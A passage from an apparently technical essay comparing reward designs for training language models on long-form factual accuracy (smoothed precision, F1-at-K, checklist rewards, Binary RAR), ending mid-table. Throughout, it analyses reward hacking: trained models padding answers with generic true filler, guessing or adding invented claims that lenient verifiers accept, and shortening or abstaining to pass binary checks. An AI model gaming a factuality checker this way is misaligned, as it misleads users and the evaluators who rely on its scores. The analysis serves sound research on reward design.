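where w is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise. A response that breaks the required format, with reasoning first and then an answer, gets −1. The checker reads only the answer, so the model can write down a doubtful date in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer without any penalty.

The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, as it was before this training. Its prompt tells it to write its own answer to the question first, then decide which of the two answers follows the instructions better and has higher quality. It is also told not to verify facts or let length influence the verdict. Chen and colleagues call this the relevance term, although it measures general quality.

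They first tried using a language model to pick fact-seeking questions out of real conversations, but it sorted them unreliably. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions, giving it real user prompts and fact-seeking questions from the LongFact dataset as examples. They used the first 3,000 for the supervised training described earlier and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, which produced only 17.5 supported claims per response. Training made one pass over the prompts, with four sampled responses each. If one response in a group wins the judge's comparison and the other three lose, a weight of μ = 0.1 adds 0.075 to the winner's advantage and subtracts 0.025 from each of the others. For comparison, the strict verifier's independent errors give B's precision ratio a standard deviation of 0.06.

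For testing, Chen and colleagues replaced the training checker with the original VeriScore's extractor and verifier, and the small judge with GPT-4o. This guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one checker, but not against habits that any checker of this design rewards, such as stating the obvious. They acknowledge this risk and note that no human checked the answers.

Their offline baseline, DPO on about 3,700 length-matched pairs, had an average precision of 67.8% over six benchmarks, close to the 68.1% from online training with μ = 0.1 and λ = 0. Its win rate against the untrained model was much lower, at 37.8% compared with 54.4% for online training.

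Matching the lengths worked, since the DPO model's answers contained more supported claims than the starting model's. But matching lengths doesn't constrain which claims an answer makes. Of two equally long answers, the one that sticks to general statements will usually have higher factual precision, and the way pairs were selected allowed it to be preferred.

### Every row of the ablation

Chen and colleagues trained with different combinations of the three terms and report averages over the six benchmarks. Precision and win rate against the untrained model are percentages, and claims are counts per response.

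| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
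| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main model uses precision and relevance without the detail bonus. The paper describes the version with all three terms and λ = 0.01 as a reasonable alternative for readers who want more detail.

### Why precision alone produced more claims

In the precision-only row, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, or from 17.5 to 30.0 measured from the supervised model. This looks odd at first because a reward for precision should shorten answers.

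Smoothing explains little of this. At a constant precision of 70%, going from 25 to 40 claims raises S/(n+1) only from 0.673 to 0.683. The break-even test gives a stronger reason. Suppose a response has 25 claims and the verifier accepts 14, for a smoothed ratio of 0.54. The model can raise the ratio to 0.67 by deleting five unsupported claims, which leaves S unchanged. It can raise it almost as much, to 0.65, and also increase S, by keeping all 25 claims and adding ten general statements that the verifier accepts 95% of the time.

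The change in the counts suggests that the model learned both. It made fewer than half as many unsupported claims as the untrained model, and more supported ones. Some of the new supported claims were probably useful. In an example from Chen and colleagues about Bellevue Hospital in New York, their main model adds the street address, which the untrained model left out, and drops the untrained model's invented founder and false founding year.

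The win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the other source of new claims, facts that are less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker judges each claim against the evidence without seeing the question, so such an answer scores high on both precision and detail.

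Filler can also raise a response's score without removing its errors. With a perfect verifier, A's smoothed ratio is 0.82 and B's is 0.68. If B adds 31 true but irrelevant claims, its ratio passes A's, even though B still contains all twelve of its false claims. With a detail bonus of weight 0.01, B needs only 25 filler claims to score above A, and with a weight of 0.1 it needs 3.

### Why the detail bonus brought in off-topic facts

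Adding the bonus with λ = 0.01 raised both precision and detail, which Chen and colleagues call counterintuitive. On closer examination, they found that the model was including more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. Compared with the precision-only row, responses gained 8.3 supported claims and 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported, far above the rate for the model's ordinary claims. Claims this safe raise both the precision term and the detail term, and the easiest way to find them is to move away from the specific question.

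The size of the change is harder to explain. A weight of 0.01 moves the break-even point by about one percentage point, and the extra detail added only about 0.002 to the reward. The gain in precision added about 0.05, which the precision-only reward would also have given. So the precision-only run could have earned more by behaving like the run with the bonus, but it had not learned to do so. The small bonus may have pushed early updates towards longer answers, and the precision term may then have driven the rest of the change. The difference could also be due to chance, since the ablation gives one result per setting and no confidence intervals. Although the table is good evidence that both rewards favour filler, it gives only weak evidence about how much a weight of 0.01 adds.

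### What the relevance term repaired

With μ = 0.1, the win rate of the precision-only reward rose from 43.5% to 54.4%, while precision fell by 1.6 points and supported claims fell by one per response. With the small detail bonus, the changes were larger. The win rate rose from 36.9% to 51.8%, precision fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, and supported claims fell from 38.3 to 32.8. Some of the content that the judge's term removed was presumably filler that had inflated both precision and the supported-claim count.

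The kind of claim that the detail bonus adds also changed once the judge was in the reward. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 then added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so about 71% of the added claims were supported, close to the share in the rest of the answer. The added claims look more like this model's ordinary claims than like safe generalities.

Enough filler can still outweigh this protection, though. Suppose a response has 40 claims, 30 of them accepted, and winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. Without a detail bonus, the model would need to add 25 filler claims, all fully accepted, to gain as much. It would need 23 with a detail weight of λ = 0.01 and only 14 with λ = 0.1. This fits the last row of the ablation, where the win rate fell back to 45.7% as the number of supported claims reached 44.2. Anyone who raises the detail weight should probably raise the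 relevance weight too.

The judge also compares whole answers and returns one binary verdict, so a few irrelevant sentences in a good answer may not change the verdict. The main model's entry on Bellevue still contains statements that would fit almost any large hospital: it is equipped to handle emergencies, it offers a broad range of specialties, and it played a role during the COVID-19 pandemic. The entry also repeats that the hospital was founded in 1736. All of this is on topic, so a relevance judge has little reason to reject it, but it gives the reader almost no information.

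This seems to matter most on Factory-Hard, the benchmark on which the untrained model was least accurate. Supported claims there rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per response with the main model, and precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. On LongFact and FAVA, two sets of broad questions, the main model gave practically the same number of supported claims as the untrained one. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark where GPT-4o preferred the untrained model more often than not, with a win rate of 47.1% for the trained one. The main model had no search tool, so it couldn't look up new facts. Some of the gain may be knowledge it had previously left out, but a large jump in detail with a low win rate is what filler would produce.

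Independent tests of the reward have had mixed results. Amatya and colleagues trained with it for about a tenth of the original number of steps and found no measurable benefit from the relevance term. The reward still rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. In *Only Say What You Know*, the reward produced a clear gain on Llama-3.1-8B and little or none on three Qwen3 models.

Another approach is to decide in advance which facts deserve credit. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also adds a score from a preference model, a format reward, and a penalty for overly long or redundant answers. If only facts on the list earn credit, a model asked about Leon Wildes gains nothing by describing immigration law. True and relevant facts missing from the checklist also earn nothing, so the quality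 of the list limits what the model can learn to say.

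## F1-at-K targets

In F1-at-K, the trainer chooses a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and the score combines precision with progress towards K. A logarithmic bonus adds less for each further claim but sets no such target.

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced F1-at-K in 2024, in the paper that also introduced the SAFE checker and LongFact, a set of fact-seeking questions on 38 topics. Recall normally means the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody can list every relevant fact for an open question. F1-at-K therefore counts supported facts, regardless of which ones they are. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes K as the number of supported facts that the user wants.

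### One score, two formulas

Write P for precision, S/n, and R for recall, S/K capped at 1. F1-at-K is 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0. While S is at most K, the product PR is S²/(nK) and the sum P + R is S(n + K)/(nK), so the score simplifies to

2S/(n + K).

Once S passes K, recall stays at 1 and the score becomes

2S/(S + n).

K has dropped out of this formula. It equals 2P/(1 + P), so above K the score depends on precision alone.

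When S is at most K, F1-at-K equals 2S/(n + K), which is twice the smoothed precision S/(n + 1) with K in place of 1. Apart from the factor of 2, this is the precision the response would have if it contained K more claims and the verifier rejected all of them. With K = 100, the extra claims lower precision by about 17% for a response with 500 claims and by about 91% for a response with 10.

The choice of K can decide which response scores higher. With a perfect verifier, A scores higher than B up to K = 11, and B scores higher from K = 12 on. With the strict verifier, the switch happens at about K = 9.

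### The incentive changes at K

Suppose S is below K and the model adds one claim. If x is 1 when the verifier accepts the claim and 0 when it doesn't, the score changes by

2[x(n + K) − S] / [(n + K)(n + K + 1)].

Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of acceptance is above S/(n + K), which is half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed one half. Below K, any claim that the verifier is more likely to accept than reject raises the expected reward, however precise the rest of the answer is.

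Above K, the break-even threshold is the current precision, as it is for the precision ratio, apart from a tiny correction (0.703 instead of 0.700 for B). A response with 80% precision has a threshold of 0.44 just before it reaches K supported claims and 0.80 just after. A model trained on this reward should include uncertain claims until it reaches K supported ones, then add only claims it is more confident in than its average claim.

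Verdict errors affect the two sides of K differently. Above K they cancel, as they do for the precision ratio. Below K, a claim breaks even when its probability of being true is

[m − aK/J] / (n + K),

where m is the number of true claims already in the response. The term aK/J lowers the threshold, and it grows with K. When K is larger than Jm/a, the whole expression is negative, and even a claim that the model knows to be false raises the expected score.

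For A with the lenient verifier, this happens once K is above 19.5. At K = 20, the verifier accepts 8.85 of A's claims on average, so the threshold is 8.85/30 = 0.295. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability 0.30, so adding an invented claim raises A's expected score, but only by 0.0003. At K = 100, the threshold falls to 0.08. Adding ten invented claims then raises A's expected score from 0.16 to 0.20, and a response of 37 invented claims and nothing else scores as high as A.

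The strict verifier accepts only 5% of false claims, so adding invented claims would raise A's expected score only if K were above 117. The table shows the minimum probability of being true that an additional claim needs in order to raise the expected score.

| Response | K | Perfect verifier | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9 of 10 true) | 20 | 30% | 25% | any claim pays |
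| A (9 of 10 true) | 100 | 8% | 1% | any claim pays |
| B (28 of 40 true) | 20 | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| B (28 of 40 true) | 100 | 20% | 15% | any claim pays |

With K = 100, the strict verifier does little to protect A, because adding a claim that is 2% likely to be true still raises the expected reward. Zheng and colleagues measured a false-support rate of 0.55 for VeriScore on one benchmark. At that rate, adding an invented claim raises the expected reward of any response with fewer than K supported claims, because the probability of being marked supported that a claim needs to raise the reward never exceeds 0.5.

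### Noise near K

B has 28 true claims, well above K = 20, but the strict verifier accepts only 20.2 claims on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. B therefore lands below K in some scorings and above it in others, and the strict verifier's 57% threshold is a mixture of the two regimes.

The expected score also drops a little. At S = 20, each accepted claim below K adds 0.033 to B's score and each one above K adds 0.022, so an error downwards lowers the score more than an equal error upwards raises it. B's expected score is about 0.66, whereas a count of exactly 20.2 would give 0.67. If the verdict errors within the response have a correlation of 0.1, the loss grows to about 0.03. Even with independent errors, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across repeated scorings. I would worry more about the accompanying shift in target length than about the lower score.

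That shift can be large. A response with B's mix of true and false claims needs 29 claims to reach 20 supported ones under a perfect verifier, about 27 under the lenient one and about 40 under the strict one. A trainer who sets K = 20 with the strict verifier is in practice asking for an answer about 40% longer than a perfect verifier would require.

### How trainers and evaluators choose K

Some evaluators fix K in advance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports F1-at-64 on LongFact and F1-at-32 on questions built from Wikipedia pages. A K of 100 is also common for LongFact, where the SAFE procedure adds a request to each prompt for as many details and examples as possible. A high K is reasonable for such prompts because long responses usually contain hundreds of atomic facts, as Zhao and colleagues note.

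VeriScore instead sets K to the median number of claims that a pool of models produces on a dataset, so K depends on which models are in the pool. For biographies, Amatya and colleagues list medians from 5, for a pool of twelve models that included five variants of the terse FAITH, to 29, for a pool of one model. They kept K at 20 for biographies and 19 for general instructions, the medians of an earlier pool, because adding one new training run would have moved the values to 23 and 21 and changed every other model's score.

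A median of this kind counts all claims, but recall counts only supported ones, so a response of median length gets full recall only if the verifier accepts every claim in it. By the claim counts given earlier, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 12.0 supported claims on biographies, far below K, and 19.9 on general instructions, just above K. At those averages, the acceptance threshold for one more claim is 0.25 on biographies and 0.68 on general instructions. Although K is almost the same for both, the measure encourages guessing on biographies, where the model is least accurate, and discourages it on general instructions.

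K also has to suit the question. Suppose a narrow question has eight relevant facts and the model states all of them correctly. With K = 8 the score is 1, so adding claims can't raise it. With K = 20 the score is 0.57, and adding twelve true filler claims raises it to 1. With K = 100 the score is 0.15, and the model needs 92 of them to reach 1.

On a broad question, a low K stops rewarding detail too early. The model in the earlier example has 10 possible claims that are 98% likely to be true, 15 at 85% and 15 at 60%. With a perfect verifier, its expected score peaks at 11 claims for K = 10, at 24 or 25 for K = 20, and at all 40 for K = 100. K = 20 happens to suit a reader with an 80% threshold, who wants the first 25. With K = 100, the model would also raise its expected score by adding any further guess that is more than 23% likely to be true.

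### Training on F1-at-100

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) used F1-at-K as a training signal. They chose it over precision because a response can score high on precision by making a single safe claim. They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an offline method that needs only a desirable or undesirable label for each response, not matched pairs. They labeled a response desirable if its F1-at-100 was above 0.75.

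Amatya and colleagues describe this threshold as the model's own mean score. Huang and Chen (2024) instead fix it at 0.75, but the effect is similar, since they report that this value labelled roughly half of the responses desirable. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 gave slightly worse results.

The label sets a minimum length for a response to pass, which is 61 claims if the verifier accepts all of them and 89 if it accepts 80%. A and B would both be labeled undesirable, with scores of 0.16 and 0.40. Because verifiers make errors, an entirely true response would need about 66 claims with the lenient verifier and 116 with the strict one.

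As written, Huang and Chen's definition of recall divides the number of all claims by K, rather than the number of supported claims, so a claim that the checker rejects could still raise the score of a short answer. Their published results fit the usual definition better. Before training, the Gemma-2B model averaged 66.8 claims and 77.4% precision. The paper reports an F1-at-100 of 61.7 out of 100 for this model, and those averages give about 62 if recall counts only supported claims and about 72 if it counts all claims.

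Because KTO needs no pairs, Huang and Chen could extend it to single sentences. Their sentence-level term, which has twice the weight of the response-level term, treats each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the preceding sentences. It labels a sentence desirable only if the checker supports every claim in it. This label doesn't depend on length, so the response-level term favors more claims while the sentence-level term favors sentences with no unsupported claims. The sentence label is sensitive to false rejections. The strict verifier would accept every claim in a true three-claim sentence only 34% of the time, compared with 86% for the lenient one.

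The checker used GPT-3.5 and an English Wikipedia snapshot from December 2021. Training ran for three rounds, with new responses sampled before each. It also included general preference data to keep the models helpful.

| Model | F1-at-100 | Precision | Claims per response | Supported claims (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4 → 79.6 | 66.8 → 135.1 | 52 → 108 |
| Phi3-Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 61 → 84 |
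| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 | 121.5 → 132.6 | 87 → 104 |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies the average precision by the average number of claims. Gemma-2B, which started furthest below 100 supported claims, doubled its output, and its unsupported claims rose from about 15 to 28 per response. Llama-3-8B started closer to 100 and needed far fewer new claims. It gained about 17 supported claims, which account for most of its higher score, while its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29. Both models finished just past 100 supported claims. The two regimes predict this pattern, but three models are too few to establish it, and a fixed label threshold doesn't create quite the same incentive as the score itself.

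General preference training accounts for part of the gain. After one round on the general data alone, Gemma-2B's F1-at-100 rose to 68.9 while its precision fell to 69.9, so its answers must have become longer. Adding the factuality data raised the score to 77.1. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself and scored 61.3, no better than before training. Removing the sentence-level term lowered the one-round score from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4 to 73.3, which suggests that this term accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy.

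Huang and Chen also trained models on a mix of responses labelled by precision and responses labelled by recall. Changing the proportions shifted the model between precise and detailed answers, so a trainer can set this balance through the data as well as through K. The gains were smaller outside LongFact. The Gemma model's biography score rose from 57.0 to 59.8, while the number of claims almost doubled. Amatya and colleagues confirmed an improvement for the released checkpoint but not for the model they retrained themselves.

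### Is K arbitrary?

Chen and colleagues report precision and the number of supported claims separately and decline to report recall. They call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and argue that a dataset's median claim count doesn't reflect how many claims a complete answer could contain. They add that using the median can produce a recall above 1, which the cap prevents.

I think Chen and colleagues are right to report accuracy and detail separately for evaluation, because readers can then apply their own preferences and neither number changes when a model is added to the pool. But a training reward has to combine the two into one number, because rewarding precision alone shortens answers, as they also point out. This requires a constant that sets the weight of detail.

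Their own reward has such constants. The weight λ on the detail bonus is one, and the 1 in S/(n + 1) plays the role of K. For a response with 25 claims, 17 of them accepted, F1-at-20 has an acceptance threshold of 0.38. The smoothed ratio with a detail bonus would need λ = 0.5 to reach the same threshold, five times the largest weight that Chen and colleagues tried. To match F1-at-100, it would need λ = 2.6. The usual values of K therefore reward length much more strongly than the detail bonus does, at least until the response reaches K.

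Unlike λ, K at least has a meaning that a trainer can check against the question. The stronger objection is that one K can't suit every question in a dataset.

### A checklist in place of K

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* gives each question its own target, like the question-specific rubrics in the next section. Before training, the researchers sample eight answers per question from the pretrained model, extract the claims, and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims, remove duplicates and unimportant ones, and store the rest as a checklist. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this filtering reduces about 38 supported claims per question to 11.

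During training, a small model marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward has three main parts:

- recall, the consistent items divided by all items on the list;
- checklist precision, the consistent items divided by the consistent and contradicted ones;
- truthfulness, the average score that another small model gives to all claims in the answer, on the list or not, without looking anything up.

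The best weights they found were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The number of checklist items replaces K, so it varies with the question, and repeating a fact or adding filler does not raise recall. Suppose an answer covers six of eleven items with no contradictions, and the model could attempt a seventh. Success raises recall by 1/11, and failure lowers checklist precision by 1/7. If recall and precision have equal weights, and ignoring the truthfulness score, the attempt raises the expected reward when its chance of success is above 61%.

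Filler can still raise the truthfulness average because the average works like a precision ratio. To limit this, a separate penalty starts at 850 tokens and grows with length.

The Wikipedia check happens only once, so a false claim that reaches the checklist earns credit throughout training in every response that states it. The claim also comes from the model's own samples, so the model already tends to make it. The checker accepted about 80% of the claims from the 14-billion-parameter model. If it had the lenient verifier's error rates, about 9% of the accepted claims would be false, or roughly one item on each checklist.

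The researchers compared this reward with two simpler ones. Each training run started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, which had already been through supervised training. The table gives results on LongFact, except for the FActScore column, which covers biographies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | FActScore | Recall-at-64 | Precision | F1-at-64 | Win rate |
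|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7% | 0.403 | 0.760 | 0.507 | – |
| FActScore | 57.6% | 0.406 | 0.780 | 0.504 | 29.6% |
| FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.652 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.7% | 0.668 | 0.783 | 0.692 | 79.3% |

The checklist reward barely beats the reward that adds the number of claims, with an F1 of 0.692 against 0.685. On Factory, the hard prompt set, it scores slightly lower, 0.242 against 0.247. Its advantages are clearer in precision and win rate, but the win rate comes from a judge that ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors detailed answers. The final evaluation also uses a global K, so an answer gets no extra credit for including the right facts rather than any other supported ones. The checklist's main benefit could therefore be larger than these F1 scores indicate, or it could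 be absent.

Training directly from the pretrained model reached a higher F1-at-64 of 0.733, but the gain was smaller because that model started at 0.637. In that set-up, the researchers also tested the parts of the reward separately. With the checklist terms alone, recall rose from 0.614 to 0.729 while precision fell from 0.685 to 0.672. With truthfulness alone, precision reached 0.793 and the win rate fell to 36.8%.

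The full reward gave a recall-at-64 of 0.776, which implies about 50 or more supported claims per answer. A checklist of 11 items can account for only a fraction of these, even if some items correspond to several extracted claims. For most of a long answer, the reward therefore depends on the truthfulness model and the length penalty, not on the checklist.

The truthfulness model classified 83% of claims correctly on a test set with equal numbers of true and false ones. Its training labels came from the same Wikipedia check, so it can learn the checker's mistakes.

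Preparation takes about 20 hours on four H100 GPUs. Each training step then takes about 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 seconds when FActScore supplies the reward, because training requires no searches. The time saved makes up for the preparation after about 80 steps. Chen and colleagues avoided this preparation by running their faster version of VeriScore on 32 H100 GPUs during training.

The checklist contains only facts that the pretrained model already produced in one of eight samples, so this reward can't teach the model anything new. The researchers intend this, because they want the model to state what it knows. But the checklist for an obscure subject will be short or poor, because it reflects how much the model knows about the question, which may be less than the reader needs.

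## All-or-nothing rewards

Under every rule so far, a response can make up for a false claim with enough true ones, even if the true ones are filler. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the verifier finds no error in the response and 0 otherwise, so response B can't raise its score by adding irrelevant facts. But a single wrong verdict can decide the reward, and a longer response has more verdicts that can go wrong.

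### How errors multiply

Suppose the verifier judges each claim separately and one rejection makes the response fail. If its errors are independent, a response with n claims, m of them true, passes with probability

(1 − b)^m × a^(n − m).

An entirely true response therefore passes with probability (1 − b)^n. With the lenient verifier's b of 0.05, this probability is 0.60 for 10 claims and 0.13 for 40. b would have to be below 0.017 for an entirely true 40-claim response to pass even half the time.

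Correlated errors harm an all-or-nothing reward less than they harm a precision ratio. If the verifier's mistakes cluster in a few responses, more of the other responses contain none. The table shows how often an entirely true response passes, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.1. The second case assumes that each response has its own false-refute rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean equals the rate in the first case.

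| Verifier | 10 claims, independent | 10 claims, r = 0.1 | 40 claims, independent | 40 claims, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 70% | 13% | 45% |
| Strict | 3% | 9% | under 0.001% | 0.6% |

Under this rule, a short response with a false claim can pass more often than a longer response with none. If the lenient verifier's errors are independent, it accepts all ten claims in Response A 19% of the time, even though one is false. It accepts every claim in a flawless 40-claim response only 13% of the time.

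The rule also fails the straight-line test. In their analysis of 0-or-1 rewards, Cai and colleagues assume the verifier rejects correct answers at a fixed rate. Here, if the verifier wrongly rejects each correct claim with probability b, it rejects a fully correct response of n claims with probability 1 − (1 − b)^n, which grows with length. Subtracting the group mean can't correct for this, so long responses remain at a disadvantage.

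### No claim pays for itself

Adding a claim multiplies the probability of passing by a + Jq, where q is the probability that the claim is true, a is the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, b is the probability that it rejects a true one, and J = 1 − a − b. This factor is at most 1 − b, so if the verifier ever rejects true claims, every additional claim lowers the expected reward, even one the model is certain of. With a perfect verifier, an additional claim lowers the expected reward unless it is certain to be true. A response without claims always earns the maximum reward if the trainer counts it as free of errors.

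The writer's own errors also make longer responses less likely to pass. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, a perfect verifier passes 35% of responses with 10 claims and 1.5% of those with 40, even though both are equally accurate per claim.

Once a response contains one false claim, further false claims barely lower an all-or-nothing reward. With a perfect verifier, response A, which has one false claim, and response B, which has twelve, both get a reward of 0. A model that writes responses like B gets no more reward for correcting eleven of the twelve.

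### Groups without a signal

If every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?*, a student project on arithmetic puzzles, Yao (2026) describes this as a failure of credit assignment, because the responses may have failed in different ways. The table shows how many groups contain both a pass and a failure when the trainer samples eight responses per prompt and each claim is 90% likely to be true.

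| Verifier | 10 claims per response | 40 claims per response |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 11% |
| Lenient | 94% | 6% |
| Strict | 8% | practically none |

When the responses in a group vary in length, the one that passes is usually short. It gets an advantage of +7/8 and the other seven get −1/8 each, so the few groups that provide a training signal mostly reward short responses.

### The strict rule in training

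The long-answer reward that Wang and colleagues used in 2025 is close to this rule. It starts at 1 if a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds every claim supported by the reference material, and at 0 otherwise. It then subtracts up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for low information density. The density penalty is 0.2 for an answer that is sufficient but adds no detail, 0.1 for one with some extra information, and 0 for a rich answer.

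A bare answer that always passes therefore earns 0.8, and a rich answer earns more only if it passes more than 80% of the time. With the lenient verifier's b, even an answer with no false claims passes that often only if it has at most four claims. With a perfect verifier and claims that are each 98% likely to be true, the limit is eleven, so a penalty of 0.2 is too small to keep bare answers from earning more than long ones.

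Two choices probably made groups with mixed rewards more common. Their trainer uses dynamic sampling, which normally discards groups in which all responses earn the same reward. For questions without a reference text, they started from trivia questions that a base model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts.

They also tested whether the judge should check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Checking the full reasoning improved results when the prompt came with a document but lowered them on LongFact. They suggest the judge mistook tentative or later corrected steps for final claims. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one discarded guess in the reasoning is enough to fail a correct answer. They settled on checking a short summary of the reasoning.

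With that set-up, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47% to 79% on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark in which the model answers from a supplied document. The number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2.

### One verdict for the whole response

Chen, Asai and colleagues designed an all-or-nothing reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), and compared it with the continuous VeriScore reward. Binary RAR departs from the strict rule in three ways.

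The all-or-nothing reward skips claim extraction. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole response and eight retrieved passages of about 512 tokens each, and returns a single 0 or 1. The passages come from web pages that the researchers collected for each prompt before training, so scoring requires no live search.

Second, only a contradiction counts as an error. The verifier is instructed to pass a response that contains information missing from the passages, as long as nothing conflicts with them. If claims failed independently at the rates in Song and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, a 10-claim response would pass 75% of the time under this rule, but 0.3% of the time if undecided claims also counted as errors.

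This change removes most false refutations caused by thin evidence, but it also lets through any invented detail that the passages don't mention. The passages total about 4,000 tokens regardless of response length, so a longer response probably contains more claims that the verifier can't contradict. That would offset some of the pressure to shorten responses.

Third, training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplied by a coefficient β. For a reward r and this penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

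(its original probability) × exp(r/β).

When the reward r is either 0 or 1, training raises the probability of every error-free response by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Responses with errors become rarer. Chen, Asai and colleagues say this is why the method preserves a model's other abilities.

The result is correct for a verifier without errors, but it does not imply that the policy's answers stay the same length. Suppose the original model writes 10-claim and 40-claim answers equally often, and each claim is 90% likely to be true. Among its error-free answers, 96% are short. A policy that keeps the distribution of error-free answers will therefore almost always write short ones. If the verifier also rejects true claims at random, longer error-free answers have lower expected rewards, and a smaller β strengthens the preference for short ones.

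They found this preference in their ablation. With β = 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, which lowered both its rate of false claims and its win rate on AlpacaEval. With β = 0.003, its answers stayed informative. They claim in their lay summary that models can't exploit the reward by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but this is true only if the penalty is strong enough.

### Binary RAR against a continuous reward

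The table compares two Qwen3 models before training, after training on VeriScore, and after training on Binary RAR. The first three columns show the percentage of claims or answers that are wrong. Long answers are biographies and descriptions of real-world entities, many of them rare. Short answers are responses to questions from PopQA and GPQA. The last column is the average score on ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

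| Model and reward | Biographies, wrong | All long answers, wrong | Short answers, wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| with VeriScore | 51.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| with Binary RAR | 45.8 | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 81.9 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| with VeriScore | 61.1 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
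| with Binary RAR | 46.5 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On long answers, Binary RAR leads VeriScore by 9.2 points with the 4B model but only 3.1 with the 8B model. Its advantage is clearer on utility, where VeriScore lowered the 8B model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR lowered it by 0.8. Binary RAR also caused small losses elsewhere. The 8B model fell from 87.2 to 85.2 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and the 4B model lost half a point on the ten-benchmark average.

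Training usually lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 because longer training harmed general abilities. Stopping early makes VeriScore's utility look better than it would have after a full run, and it may make its factuality look worse.

Much of the gain on short answers comes from abstaining, since Binary RAR gives a short answer the full reward if it is correct or admits uncertainty. On PopQA, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while its abstentions rose from about 8% to 55%. Its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, so most of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers.

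In biographies, the same model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per response, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the net reduction was in incorrect claims. About five claims per biography were still wrong, which can happen under a reward that passes anything the passages don't contradict.

*Only Say What You Know* re-ran both rewards on four models and found little difference between them in VeriScore F1, which also rewards detail, averaged over five benchmarks.

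| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

These averages leave out short answers and AlpacaEval win rates, the measures on which the two rewards differed most for Qwen3-8B. Still, neither reward changed F1 by more than a point on Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, the two models in the original experiments.

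### Does a binary signal resist verdict noise?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary signal reduces the noise from verifier bias because it gives no partial credit. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues for discrete scores more generally, finding that many continuous reward models score equally good responses differently, which can lead to bad policies. It proposes clustering a neural reward model's scores so that small differences do not affect the reward.

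A precision ratio has this flaw because two equally accurate responses usually get different scores by chance. All-or-nothing scoring of separate claims does not fix it. The table compares two responses of the same length, one with no false claims and one with a single false claim. It divides the expected difference between their rewards by the standard deviation of that difference, so a higher number means that the verifier separates them more reliably.

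| Verifier and length | All-or-nothing | Precision ratio |
|---|---|---|
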